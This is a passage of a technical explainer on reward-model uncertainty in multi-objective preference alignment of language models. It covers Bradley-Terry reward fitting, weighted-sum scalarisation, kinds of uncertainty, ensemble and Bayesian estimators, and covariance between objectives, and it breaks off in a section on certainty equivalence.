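# Reward-model uncertainty in multi-objective preference alignment

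## Several objectives, several reward models and one weighted sum

Preference alignment is the stage of training in which developers adjust a language model so that its responses come closer to what people want. They collect judgements about responses, fit a second model, called the reward model, to predict those judgements with a numerical score, and train the language model to score well. Multi-objective alignment uses several scores because a response can be good in one way and bad in another. For example, a thorough answer to a question about explosives is helpful but may also be dangerous. Developers usually fit one reward model to each quality, multiply each score by a fixed weight and add the results.

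Each of those scores is an estimate from a finite number of judgements, and some estimates are much less reliable than others. Researchers studying reward-model uncertainty examine when these differences in reliability should change the balance between the objectives, and how a training procedure could account for them.

### From preference pairs to a score

The training data usually consists of preference pairs. A labeller, either a person or another AI model, sees a prompt with two responses and picks the better one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization* that these choices are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations of a good answer.

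A pick is not yet a number, and training needs a number. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, supplies the link. It assumes that each response y to a prompt x has a hidden true reward r(x, y), and that the probability of a labeller preferring y₁ to y₂ is

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%. A lead of 0.8 gives 69%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%.

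The reward model is a neural network, often the language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Developers fit it by minimising the average of −log σ(r̂(x, y_w) − r̂(x, y_l)) over the dataset. Here y_w is the response the labeller preferred, y_l is the other one, and the hat on r̂ marks a learned score rather than the true reward. The loss is small when the model scores the preferred response well above the other.

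Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding the same constant to every score for a prompt does not change the predicted preferences. Rafailov and colleagues show that it does not change the best policy either. A harmlessness score of 0.6 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the score of another response to the same prompt. In practice, reward models do not reliably share a scale, even though the formula ties a lead of 0.8 to a definite probability. Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Panacea*, found that the scores of their own reward models differed by a factor of five from those of a published one, and multiplied them by five to make the two match. These differences in scale matter little until scores from different models are added.

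Some developers ask people to rate responses instead of picking between them, but the scores from a model trained on those ratings are still estimates. In *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) used a dataset in which people rated 37,000 responses from 0 to 4 on five attributes, including helpfulness and verbosity. They trained one network by least squares to predict several ratings at once.

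### Training against the score

In this context researchers call the language model a policy: a rule that assigns a probability π(y | x) to each possible response y to a prompt x. Simply maximising the score would be unwise, because a reward model is accurate only on text resembling its training data, and an unrestrained policy soon drifts away from such text. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty:

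maximise E[r̂(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π_ref is the reference model, normally the language model before this stage of training. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two models match and grows as they differ more. A larger β penalizes this divergence more strongly, which keeps the policy closer to the reference. When developers pursue this objective with a reinforcement learning algorithm and human judgements, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

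The objective has an exact solution:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r̂(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. The proof is short. For any policy π, the quantity to be maximised equals β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence between π and the policy just written down. The first term does not depend on π, and the second vanishes only when the two policies coincide.

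The optimal policy therefore favours higher-scoring responses more than the reference model does, without always choosing the highest-scoring one. The smaller β is, the stronger this preference. If the reference model produces two responses equally often and one scores 0.1 higher, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 produces the higher scorer 2.7 times as often as the other. At β = 0.02, the setting in the RLHF experiments of Zhong and colleagues, the ratio is about 150. Real training only approximates this optimum, but the sensitivity matters because an error of 0.1 in the learned score moves the policy as far as a real difference of 0.1 would.

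### The reward vector and its weights

A labeller's overall choice between responses combines several criteria. Zhong and colleagues describe labellers who agree on which response is better in each respect but choose different winners overall, because they weigh those respects differently. Asking about each quality separately removes that source of conflict. In *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) used data of this kind, taking 10,000 examples from the BeaverTails dataset with separate preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness.

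Each such quality is an objective. With one reward model per objective, a response receives a list of scores, its reward vector. Suppose that a prompt touches on something hazardous, that response A answers it in full, and that response B answers more guardedly:

| | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Sum at equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 2.0 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Response B | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

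Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a labeller who considers only helpfulness would prefer A about 69% of the time, and one who considers only harmlessness would prefer B about 65% of the time.

The same situation arises when comparing whole policies by their average scores. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well on every objective and strictly better on at least one. The policies that no other policy dominates make up the Pareto front, where improving one objective means giving up some of another. Dominance alone doesn't determine which policy on the front to choose.

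To pick one, developers choose non-negative weights w₁, …, w_m that sum to one and rank responses by w₁r₁ + … + w_m r_m. This is called linear scalarisation because it turns a vector into a single number, or scalar. In the example, with weight w on helpfulness, A scores 2.0w + 0.6(1 − w) = 0.6 + 1.4w, while B scores 1.2 whatever w is. A therefore ranks first when w exceeds 0.6/1.4, or about 0.43. At equal weights, A scores 1.3 and B scores 1.2.

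That margin depends on the scale of each model's scores. If the harmlessness model produced scores five times as large, equal weights would give A 2.5 and B 3.6, and B would win comfortably. Equal weights therefore only loosely reflect how much anyone values helpfulness and harmlessness, because their effect depends on the particular reward models and their scales.

### Where the weighted sum enters

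Multi-objective RLHF is the most direct use. The developer puts the weighted sum in the place of the single score and trains as before:

maximise E[w₁r̂₁(x, y) + … + w_m r̂_m(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The optimum keeps its form, with the weighted sum in the exponent. This approach is attractive partly because all the methods for a single reward still apply. However, each choice of weights needs its own training run. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) point out in *Rewarded soups* that small changes in the weights may change the solution a great deal, so a developer who wants to offer the whole front needs many runs. Zhou and colleagues reduced the computation needed for each run by building the weighted sum into a loss on preference pairs, a method they call multi-objective direct preference optimisation.

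Rame and colleagues instead applied the weighting after training. They trained one model per reward model, all from the same starting point, and then averaged the models' parameters in the desired proportions. Two objectives need two training runs, however many trade-offs the developer wants to try later. In a test on news summaries with a seven-billion-parameter model, one reward model judged completeness and the other factuality. The averaged models traced a front close to the one obtained by training a separate model for each weighting. On a measure of the area left uncovered, where lower is better, they scored 0.367 against 0.340. On summaries of Reddit posts they did slightly better than the separately trained models, at 1.176 against 1.186.

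Another option is to combine the models' predictions during generation, leaving their parameters unchanged. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, take models π₁, …, π_m, each trained for one objective, and choose at every step the next token (a word or piece of a word) that maximises the product of π₁ to the power w₁, π₂ to the power w₂, and so on. This rule is based on the formula for the KL-penalised optimum, in which each πᵢ is proportional to π_ref · exp(r̂ᵢ/β). The weighted product is therefore proportional to π_ref · exp((w₁r̂₁ + … + w_m r̂_m)/β), which is the policy that multi-objective RLHF aims at. The identity holds for whole responses and perfectly trained models, and choosing greedily token by token approximates it.

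With equal weights on helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, this decoding method achieved an overall reward 12.8% higher than parameter averaging did, although retraining, which takes more compute, still balanced harmlessness and humour better. Shi and colleagues measured those rewards with off-the-shelf reward models, so any errors in those models also entered the comparison. They partly acknowledge this, warning that higher rewards alone are not enough to show that a method is better, since a policy can over-optimise its score.

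The simplest way to use the weighted sum, which needs no new objective, is to sample several responses to a prompt, compute the sum for each and keep the response with the highest. Wang and colleagues repeatedly fine-tuned a model on responses selected this way. They also allowed negative weights, so a user could ask for helpfulness while penalizing verbosity.

Weights can also fail to have the effect the developer intended. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, report that current reinforcement learning with group relative policy optimisation, a popular algorithm, commonly adds up all the rewards. The algorithm samples a group of responses to a prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. They found that when one objective was much easier than the others, the model often optimised for it regardless of the weights.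 A reward whose scores vary widely can also dominate the sum, even when the other rewards have substantial weights (*Decomposer*, 2026).

Adding the rewards before normalising also hides the individual rewards behind each total. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves that, under this algorithm, all reward vectors with the same weighted sum produce the same training signal for a response if the rest of its group stays the same. With equal weights, rewards of (2.0, 0.6) therefore have the same effect as (1.3, 1.3), and the total doesn't show whether the 0.6 is much less reliable than the 2.0. As a remedy, *GDPO* normalises each reward within the group before adding. This gave better results than adding first in tests on tool use, mathematics and coding, but the rewards in those tests came largely from automatic checks, such as whether an output had the right format, rather than from models of human preference.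 Normalising also doesn't address reliability, because after division by the standard deviation, scores that differ only by noise have the same spread as accurate ones.

### What the weighted sum takes for granted

All these procedures use learned rewards in place of the true ones and treat the weights as known constants, although somebody had to choose them. Zhou and colleagues write the ideal objective with the true reward vector, then write the practical objective as the same formula with the learned vector in its place. No term records how many judgements a score is based on or how far the labellers agreed. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Orchestrator*, observe that existing methods rely on manually specified weights and that users often struggle to say what the right ones are.

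Point-estimate scalarisation means adding best-guess scores with fixed weights and optimising the sum as if it were exact. In statistics, a point estimate is a best guess reported without any indication of how wrong it might be.

Learned weights have the same problem as hand-picked ones. *Preference Orchestrator* trains a small network to predict suitable weights from the prompt. Its training targets come from the reward models' scores for responses that labellers preferred, with more weight given to the objectives on which such a response scores highly. The weights vary sensibly between, say, a technical question and a request for a poem, but they are still single estimates. Because they derive from the learned scores, an error in the harmlessness model can distort both the harmlessness score and its weight.

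The KL penalty offers some protection because it keeps the policy near text on which the reward models are more likely to be right. But it depends only on how far the policy moves from the reference model, regardless of which score prompted the move. It therefore penalizes a step towards well-measured helpfulness as much as an equally long step towards poorly measured harmlessness.

A fixed weighted sum can also miss Pareto-optimal policies where the front is not convex, as Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*. However, Zhong and colleagues prove that the front has no non-convex regions if the policy can represent every probability distribution over responses. This problem would remain even if the rewards were known perfectly, so fixing it and accounting for reward uncertainty are separate tasks.

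If the harmlessness data contain thousands of comparisons involving guarded answers like B and hardly any involving answers like A, then B's score of 1.2 is reliable, while A's 0.6 is a guess, and the true value might as easily be 0.9 or 0.2. At equal weights, A should win only if its true harmlessness is above 0.4. If it is 0.2, A's sum falls to 1.1 and B should win; A would then need a helpfulness weight above 0.56, rather than the 0.43 implied by the estimate. Point-estimate scalarisation at equal weights trains towards A whichever value is true, and as strongly as if thousands of labellers had confirmed the 0.6. Should the developer lower A's score because of this uncertainty, and if so by how much, or is 0.6 still the right number to use because it is the best available guess?

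## What can be uncertain about a reward model, and how it is estimated

How a developer should treat response A's harmlessness score of 0.6 depends partly on why the score is uncertain. The training data may contain too few comparisons involving answers like A, or many on which the labellers disagreed. Their judgements may also be impossible to describe properly with a single score. Collecting more data helps in only some of these cases, and the common methods of estimating uncertainty detect only some of them.

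### Kinds of uncertainty

Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the true reward that comes from limited data, so more data could reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty is variation in the judgements, which remains however many the developer collects. Misspecification means that the developer is fitting a class of models that does not contain a correct one, so more data only brings the fit closer to the best model in that class. Uncertainty about the weights is about how much each objective should count, and it can remain even if every score is exact.

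For a single judgement, epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty add up. Let Y equal 1 if a labeller prefers response y₁ and 0 otherwise, and let p be the probability that Y equals 1. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of ways to estimate reward uncertainty, uses the standard decomposition

Var(Y) = Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)].

Var(p) is the epistemic part, since it measures how unsure the developer is about p. The rest is the aleatoric part, the variance that a judgement would have even if the developer knew p exactly. Suppose every value of p seemed equally plausible beforehand, and then two labellers disagree. Var(p) is 0.05 and the aleatoric part is 0.20. If 200 labellers split evenly instead, the two parts are about 0.001 and 0.249. The total is 0.25 in both cases, so the next judgement is equally hard to predict, but with 200 labellers the developer is much more certain that opinion is evenly divided.

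### Two raters and a blunt medical answer

Suppose a patient asks whether a lump is likely to be cancer. One answer states the probability in a single sentence, and another gives the same figure more gently. One physician prefers the blunt answer and another prefers the gentle one. Their disagreement alone doesn't show which kind of uncertainty is at work, but further data could:

| Further data | Possible result | What it would suggest |
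|---|---|---|
| The same two physicians choose again a month later | Their choices change | Aleatoric variation within each person |
| 200 more physicians choose | The split settles near 70 to 30 | Epistemic uncertainty about the average has shrunk, and the aleatoric split remains |
| The prompt now includes the patient's history | The physicians agree | Hidden context: each had imagined a different patient |
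| The physicians say separately which answer is more accurate and which is kinder | They agree on both | They weigh accuracy and kindness differently |
| The physicians also compare both answers with a third, cautious one | Their preferences form a cycle | Misspecification: no single score fits |

Whether variation in labels counts as aleatoric depends on what the developer records. Two physicians may each choose consistently and for good reasons, yet their disagreements will appear random if the model receives only the text. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, notes that labels also reflect fatigue, task instructions, expertise and disagreement about values.

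When real physicians disagree, missing information is a plausible first explanation. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by physicians of whether a model's answer met a stated criterion. The graders split on 22.5% of the cases. In a separate exercise, physicians had tagged some of the prompts by kind of uncertainty. Graders split 28.0% of the time when the prompt lacked context or was ambiguous, but only 13.4% when the only uncertainty was medical, which is close to the 13.2% for prompts with no uncertainty.

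Missing context, which Borgohain and Mariathas class as reducible uncertainty, can be reduced by rewriting the vague prompt but not by collecting more ratings of it. The tags explain only about 3.4% of the variation in disagreement, and differences in how lenient physicians are account for only 2.4% of the variation in the judgements. Much of the rest could be inconsistency within each physician, but we can't tell from these data because nobody graded the same case twice. Nearly all the cases had exactly two graders, so most disagreements are one-to-one ties like the one above.

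If the physicians agree on accuracy and on kindness, further comparisons on either quality won't resolve their disagreement. The developer could instead learn each physician's weights by asking them to choose between different combinations of the two. Somebody would still have to decide whose weights the model should follow.

A Bradley-Terry reward cannot exactly fit the cycle in the last row of the table. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of each preference equal a difference between two scores, so the log-odds around any closed loop of comparisons must sum to zero. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that an exact Bradley-Terry reward exists only if they do. Suppose physicians prefer the blunt answer to the gentle one, the gentle one to the cautious one and the cautious one to the blunt one, each with probability 69%. Each preference then has log-odds of 0.8, and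 the three sum to 2.4. With equally many comparisons of each pair, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, and more data would make that wrong prediction look more certain.

Passing the cycle test doesn't guarantee that the reward model measures medical quality either. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* points out that a systematic preference for concise answers or familiar formats fits Bradley-Terry scores perfectly. The blunt answer might win only because it is short, and the reward model would then predict the labels well while measuring something other than medical quality.

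### What comparisons cannot identify

Some quantities would remain unknown even with unlimited comparisons and a correct model. One is the arbitrary constant added to all of a prompt's scores, which is harmless in training but can badly distort an estimate of uncertainty. Suppose one harmlessness model scores response A at 0.6 and response B at 1.2, while another scores them at 2.6 and 3.2. The standard deviation of A's score across the two models is 1.4, even though both models give B the same 0.6 lead over A.

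*RewardUQ* deals with this by adding a term to the training loss that keeps scores centred near zero, and remarks that developers often overlook the step. The developer can also measure the uncertainty of the lead directly:

Var(r̂_B − r̂_A) = Var(r̂_B) + Var(r̂_A) − 2 Cov(r̂_B, r̂_A).

In the example this is zero, because the errors in the two scores move together and cancel.

For a fixed list of items, the data determine relative scores only if chains of comparisons link every item to every other. Language models rarely produce the same response twice, so a reward model has to infer these links from similarities between responses. *ResponseRank* (2025) concludes that scores are meaningfully comparable only between items, or features of items, that similar training comparisons connect. If no training comparison resembles response A against response B, the difference between their scores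 depends mostly on how the network happens to extrapolate.

The scale of the scores is less obvious. A more general version of the Bradley-Terry formula is

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ((r₁ − r₂)/s),

where s measures how noisy the judgements are. Comparisons determine only the ratio (r₁ − r₂)/s, and the usual formula just sets s to one, as *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) makes explicit. If careful raters prefer the better of two answers 88% of the time, the model learns a lead of 2. If hurried raters notice the same difference only 73% of the time, it learns a lead of 1.

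Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, multiply the reward difference by a consistency factor that depends on the rater's characteristics, and estimate the factor and the reward together. A careful rater gets a large factor, and a rater who tends to choose the worse answer gets a negative one. Because doubling every factor and halving every reward leaves the preference probabilities unchanged, they have to fix part of the factor in advance. They can then tell from the data that one rater is more consistent than another, but the unit of reward still depends on an assumption.

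Helpfulness and harmlessness scores therefore have no common unit of value. A lead of 1 in harmlessness means that raters would pick the safer response 73% of the time, which reflects how reliably they notice the difference, not how much harm it would do. A missing disclaimer that everyone notices can produce a bigger lead than a dangerous dosage error that most raters miss. Rescaling both sets of scores to the same spread doesn't help, because equal spread doesn't imply equal importance. Ratings from 0 to 4 avoid some of these problems, but even with these, the weights have to set how many points of harmlessness a point of helpfulness is worth.

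### Estimating the uncertainty

Most researchers use an ensemble. The developer trains several reward models on the same data from different random starting points, sometimes with a different random resample of the data for each. Every member scores the response. The average serves as the score and the standard deviation as its uncertainty. Where comparisons are plentiful, all the members have to fit them and end up close together, but elsewhere they are free to differ. Five members that each score both objectives, with any constants removed, might rate response A as follows:

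| Member | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 1.9 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 0.14 |
| Harmlessness | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.29 |

Training several complete models takes a lot of compute, so developers often vary only a small part. One method places several small networks on top of a single frozen language model, which gives them all the same embedding, a list of numbers representing the prompt and response. Another trains several sets of LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapters, small matrices that adjust the weights of a frozen model. Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained model. It scores the response several times, switching off a new random selection of the network's units each time, and treats the scores as if they came from separate models.

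The Laplace approximation also starts from one trained model. In its simplest form, a Bayesian last layer, the reward is a linear function r = θᵀz of the embedding z, and only θ is uncertain. The developer assumes a normal prior for θ with mean zero and variance 1/λ in every direction, then finds the most probable θ given the data. The curvature at that point indicates how quickly other values become implausible:

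H = λI + Σ p(1 − p)(z_w − z_l)(z_w − z_l)ᵀ.

The sum runs over the comparisons, z_w and z_l are the embeddings of the preferred and rejected responses, and p is the predicted probability of that preference. The approximation treats θ as normally distributed with covariance H⁻¹, so the reward of a response with embedding z has standard deviation √(zᵀH⁻¹z).

Each comparison adds information in the direction in which its two embeddings differ, and adds the most when the prediction is close to 50%. If the embeddings differ by 1 in a single direction, every prediction is 50%, and λ = 1, then four comparisons give H = 2 and a standard deviation of 0.71, while 400 give H = 101 and a standard deviation of 0.10. The standard deviation of B's lead over A is calculated with z_B − z_A in place of z, which removes anything the two embeddings share.

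In *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues apply the Laplace approximation to LoRA weights instead of the last layer, so that the uncertainty covers more of the network. They report that using these uncertainty estimates reduced over-optimisation when they selected the best of several sampled responses.

Ensembles and the Laplace approximation mainly capture epistemic uncertainty. For aleatoric uncertainty, the developer can give the reward model a head, or output layer, that produces a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each response. Given a rating R, the training loss is, apart from a constant,

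(R − μ)²/(2s²) + log s.

A small s increases the penalty for errors, while the log s term penalizes making s larger than necessary. If half the raters score the blunt answer 1 out of 4 for tact and the other half score it 4, the best fit is μ = 2.5 and s = 1.5. Ten thousand more ratings in the same proportions would not change s.

Quantile regression can show more of the shape of the rating distribution. For a chosen level τ, the model predicts the value below which a fraction τ of the ratings should fall. The loss is τ for each point by which the rating exceeds the prediction and 1 − τ for each point by which it falls short. At τ = 0.1, the loss per point is therefore nine times as large for a prediction that is too high as for one that is too low, which pushes the prediction down until about a tenth of the ratings lie below it. For the tact ratings, the low quantiles would be 1 and the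 high ones 4, so the developer would see two groups of ratings rather than only their average.

Both methods work best with ratings, because comparisons give little information about noise in the reward itself. For example, a labeller is predicted to prefer one response about 69% of the time if its reward is exactly 0.8 higher than the other's, but also if its mean reward is 1.2 higher and each reward has normally distributed noise with variance 1.6. *RewardUQ* avoids this ambiguity by assuming that the reward is noise-free and attributing all the aleatoric uncertainty to the labeller's choice.

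### The covariance matrix of the reward vector

A developer who optimises a weighted sum needs to know how uncertain the sum is, and the uncertainty of each objective alone doesn't determine that. The covariance matrix C of the reward vector supplies what is missing. Its entry C_ij is the covariance between the scores for objectives i and j, and its diagonal holds the variances. For two objectives,

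Var(w₁r₁ + w₂r₂) = w₁²C₁₁ + w₂²C₂₂ + 2w₁w₂C₁₂.

For the five-member ensemble above, the matrix is:

| | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.020 | −0.040 |
| Harmlessness | −0.040 | 0.085 |

Members that give A a higher helpfulness score give it a lower harmlessness score, perhaps because their estimates of how much dangerous detail it contains differ. With equal weights, the weighted sum of the two scores has a standard deviation of 0.08. Calculating this from the two variances alone, assuming no correlation, would give 0.16. If the covariance were +0.040, the standard deviation would be 0.22.

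The difference can change the comparison with B, whose sum is 1.2. Combining A's lowest harmlessness score, 0.2, with its average helpfulness score, 2.0, gives 1.1, so A loses. But the member that gave A 0.2 for harmlessness also gave it 2.2 for helpfulness, so that member's sum for A is 1.2, which ties with B. No member ranks A below B. When B's scores are also uncertain, the developer needs the covariance matrix of the difference between the two reward vectors.

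The off-diagonal entry can be estimated only if each ensemble member scores both objectives. Developers who train separate ensembles for helpfulness and harmlessness have no reason to pair a given member of one with a given member of the other. Even with proper pairs, a small ensemble estimates covariances badly. In a simulation in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024), ignoring uncertainty gave a risk measure of 0.034, and using the true covariance matrix reduced it to 0.008. A matrix estimated from five members reduced it only to 0.023, and one estimated from three increased it to 0.052. The matrix covered errors across responses, not objectives, so the numbers don't apply directly here, but estimating a covariance from three members is difficult in either case.

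This matrix differs from the covariance of scores across responses, though the two are easily confused. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) argues that attributes such as helpfulness, correctness and coherence usually covary positively, because better responses tend to be better in several ways at once. This pattern across responses doesn't show whether the errors in their scores are related.

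Covariance also depends on both correlation and scale. *CorrGRPO* (2026) gives an example with three rewards, two of them strongly correlated and the third on a much larger scale. The third reward's variance makes up about 91% of the sum of the covariance matrix's entries. Although the third reward is only weakly correlated with the other two, its covariance with each of them is slightly larger than their covariance with each other. Because the objectives have no common unit, a large entry in C may only reflect the scale of a reward model.

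### URM and QRM

Two reward models from 2024 learn a distribution for each attribute and then combine them. One is URM, which Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*. They started from existing eight-billion-parameter Llama reward models and replaced the output layer with one that gives a mean and a standard deviation for each attribute. They trained it on HelpSteer 2, a dataset of attribute ratings, and combined the attribute scores with weights that are either preset or supplied by a small gating network.

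Lou and colleagues tried two training losses. One maximises the likelihood of the ratings, much like the loss for μ and s above. The other draws a random score r = μ + αs, with α from a standard normal distribution, and minimises its squared distance from the rating R. Averaged over α, this loss equals (μ − R)² + s². It is smallest at s = 0 however much the ratings vary, so there is no reason to interpret the s learned this way as the spread of human judgements.

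Yet this version did better on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 prompts that checks whether a reward model scores the preferred response above the rejected one. With the stronger of the two starting models, it scored 92.9, against 91.7 for the likelihood version and 92.0 for an otherwise identical model that outputs single numbers. With the weaker starting model, the corresponding scores were 89.9, 87.6 and 88.3. The likelihood version, whose loss does fit a spread, was the least accurate both times. But the benchmark tests only how responses are ranked, so it provides little evidence about the quality of the uncertainty estimates.

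URM sets every covariance between attributes to zero. Lou and colleagues assume that the attributes are independent, on the grounds that the model scores them separately, but raters who find an answer incorrect may well find it unhelpful too. URM also defines total aleatoric uncertainty as the plain sum of the attribute variances. Even if the attributes were independent, calculating the variance of a weighted sum would require multiplying each variance by the square of its attribute's weight, so the plain sum can overstate the importance of an attribute that hardly affects the reward.

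The URME method estimates epistemic uncertainty by training three URMs and taking the largest gap between any two of their rewards. If the developer measures this gap on the combined reward, it reflects correlated errors across attributes, because each model has already combined its own scores. But the gap doesn't show which objective caused the disagreement, and three models give only a crude estimate.

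Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, describes QRM, which trains a set of linear layers on a frozen eight-billion-parameter Llama model, one for each quantile of each attribute. A gating network then produces weights g₁, …, g_M from the prompt, and QRM combines the attributes level by level:

Q(τ) = g₁Q₁(τ) + … + g_M Q_M(τ).

Adding quantiles at the same level gives the distribution the weighted sum would have if all the attributes rose and fell together, so that a rating at the tenth percentile for helpfulness always came with one at the tenth percentile for harmlessness. This is not a mixture, although Dorka calls it one. QRM therefore implicitly assumes the strongest possible positive dependence between attributes, whereas URM assumes no correlation, and neither estimates the dependence from the data. If two attributes each have a standard deviation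 of 1 and a weight of 0.5, the standard deviation of the weighted sum is 0.71 under URM's assumption and 1 under QRM's. It would be 0 if the attributes moved in exactly opposite directions.

The mean of the sum is the same in all three cases, so the mistake can't be detected from ranking accuracy. QRM scored 91.2 on RewardBench, against 90.8 for ArmoRM, a similar design of the same size that outputs single numbers. Dorka acknowledges that QRM models only aleatoric uncertainty, so a wide distribution suggests that people disagree, but the developer can't use it to judge whether the model has seen enough similar answers.

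### RewardUQ's comparison of methods

Most researchers choose one estimator and test it only for its intended use. In February 2026, *RewardUQ* compared four directly: an ensemble of 20 small networks on a shared embedding, an ensemble of eight LoRA adapters, Monte Carlo dropout with 20 samples, and a Bayesian last layer. The underlying models were general Qwen 3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and versions with up to 8 billion parameters already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. The LoRA and dropout methods, which adjust the language model itself, were run only on models of up to 4 billion parameters because of the compute they require. *RewardUQ* trained each method on three preference datasets, of about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 pairs, and evaluated it on RewardBench.

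Every method gives a response an interval, its score plus or minus a multiple of its estimated standard deviation. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals of the two responses don't overlap. Let T and F be the numbers of true and false predictions, and CT and CF the numbers of confident ones among them. The ranking score is

RS = CT/(T + 0.2F) − CF/(F + 0.2T).

The score rises with confidence in correct predictions and falls with confidence in wrong ones. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 comparisons right, 40 of them confidently, and is confident in 4 of its 20 mistakes. Its score is 40/84 − 4/36, or about 0.37, on a scale from −1 to 1.

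The Bayesian last layer had the highest ranking score in most settings but fell behind the ensemble of small networks on UltraFeedback, the smallest dataset. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of estimator. Methods that rely on a frozen embedding did much better with a model already trained on preferences than with a general one, where they did worse than LoRA ensembles and dropout. Increasing model size brought diminishing returns, which *RewardUQ* attributes to the larger models' overconfidence.

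Some design choices limit what these results can show. To save computation, the Bayesian method leaves out the factor p(1 − p) from H. That factor is never more than a quarter, so the simplified formula gives each comparison at least four times its proper weight, and its intervals aren't true posterior intervals. The overlap test also ignores any error that the two responses share, even though such an error cancels when they are compared. The study used one overall preference score and no reinforcement learning, so it can't show which method gives the most useful covariance matrix or the best trained policy.

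### Calibration and errors that all members share

A reward model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, when it gives one response a 70% chance of being preferred, labellers should prefer that response 70% of the time. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the mean prediction and the observed frequency across bins of predictions, weighted by bin size. In *RewardUQ*, this error generally stayed below 0.10.

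A model that predicts 50% for every pair is useless, but it is perfectly calibrated if the evaluation includes each pair in both orders, as *RewardUQ* does. *RewardUQ* also penalises intervals whose upper bound is below the observed frequency or whose lower bound is above it. This error was typically below 0.04, although it rose sharply for the ensemble of small networks on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Bounds of 0 and 100% would also avoid any penalty, so this error has to be read alongside the ranking score. Good average calibration can also hide poor calibration on rare cases, such as the harmlessness of answers like A, and training may make those cases much more common.

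Ensembles have a further weakness: if every member makes the same mistake, their disagreement is zero. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured a version of this problem for models that predict the next token. They pooled the members' predictions and divided the average member's avoidable loss into two parts:

average loss − minimum loss = (average loss − pooled loss) + (pooled loss − minimum loss).

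The minimum is the loss that would remain with perfect predictions. The first bracket is the uncertainty measured by the members' disagreement, and the second is the error that remains after pooling, which disagreement does not measure. Both shrank as models grew, but the second shrank faster, so disagreement accounted for a growing share of the uncertainty. The size of that share depends on an estimate of the minimum loss.

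Ensemble members that share much of their training disagree less. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues let models share the first half of training and then continue separately, their fitted law implied about 63% less disagreement than between independently trained models. Pairs of LoRA adapters on a late checkpoint disagreed a quarter to half as much as pairs of fully trained continuations from that checkpoint. Adding a penalty to force more disagreement mostly made individual members worse.

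These measurements are for language models, and the percentages may not hold for reward models. Still, the members of the low-compute reward ensembles described above share a complete pretrained network and differ only in a small added part, so their disagreement probably understates epistemic uncertainty as well. They are also trained on the same labels. If the labellers tended to mistake a calm tone for safety, all five members could score a calmly worded but dangerous answer as harmless. More judgements from the same labellers would only strengthen that agreement, and the developer would need people who check the content to discover the error.

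## When uncertainty changes the best trade-off and when it does not

Suppose the developer has measured how uncertain response A's harmlessness score of 0.6 is. It might seem obvious that a very uncertain score should count for less. But there is a simple argument for leaving it at 0.6: if 0.6 is the right average over everything the true reward might be, then a policy trained on it does as well in expectation as any policy could. This property is called certainty equivalence, because the best choice under uncertainty is the one that would be best if every unknown were certain to equal its average. The argument has five premises:

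1. The combined score is linear in the rewards.
2. The developer knows the weights, or errors in the weights are uncorrelated with errors in the rewards.
3. The developer is risk-neutral, so only the expected combined score matters.
4. The scores used in training are true posterior means, which average the reward over all the values that remain plausible given the data, in proportion to their probability.
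5. Nobody can learn anything more before the system acts, and the system can't ask a question or abstain.

If all five conditions hold, uncertainty estimates do not help in choosing a policy. In practice, each can fail, and the right response depends on which one does.

### Why the average is enough

The argument starts from a probability distribution over reward functions, like the one that Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive from an expert's behaviour. Here the evidence is preference data. Write E for the average over that distribution and w·r for the weighted sum of the rewards. By the definition of covariance,

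E[w·r] = E[w]·E[r] + Cov(w₁, r₁) + … + Cov(w_m, r_m).

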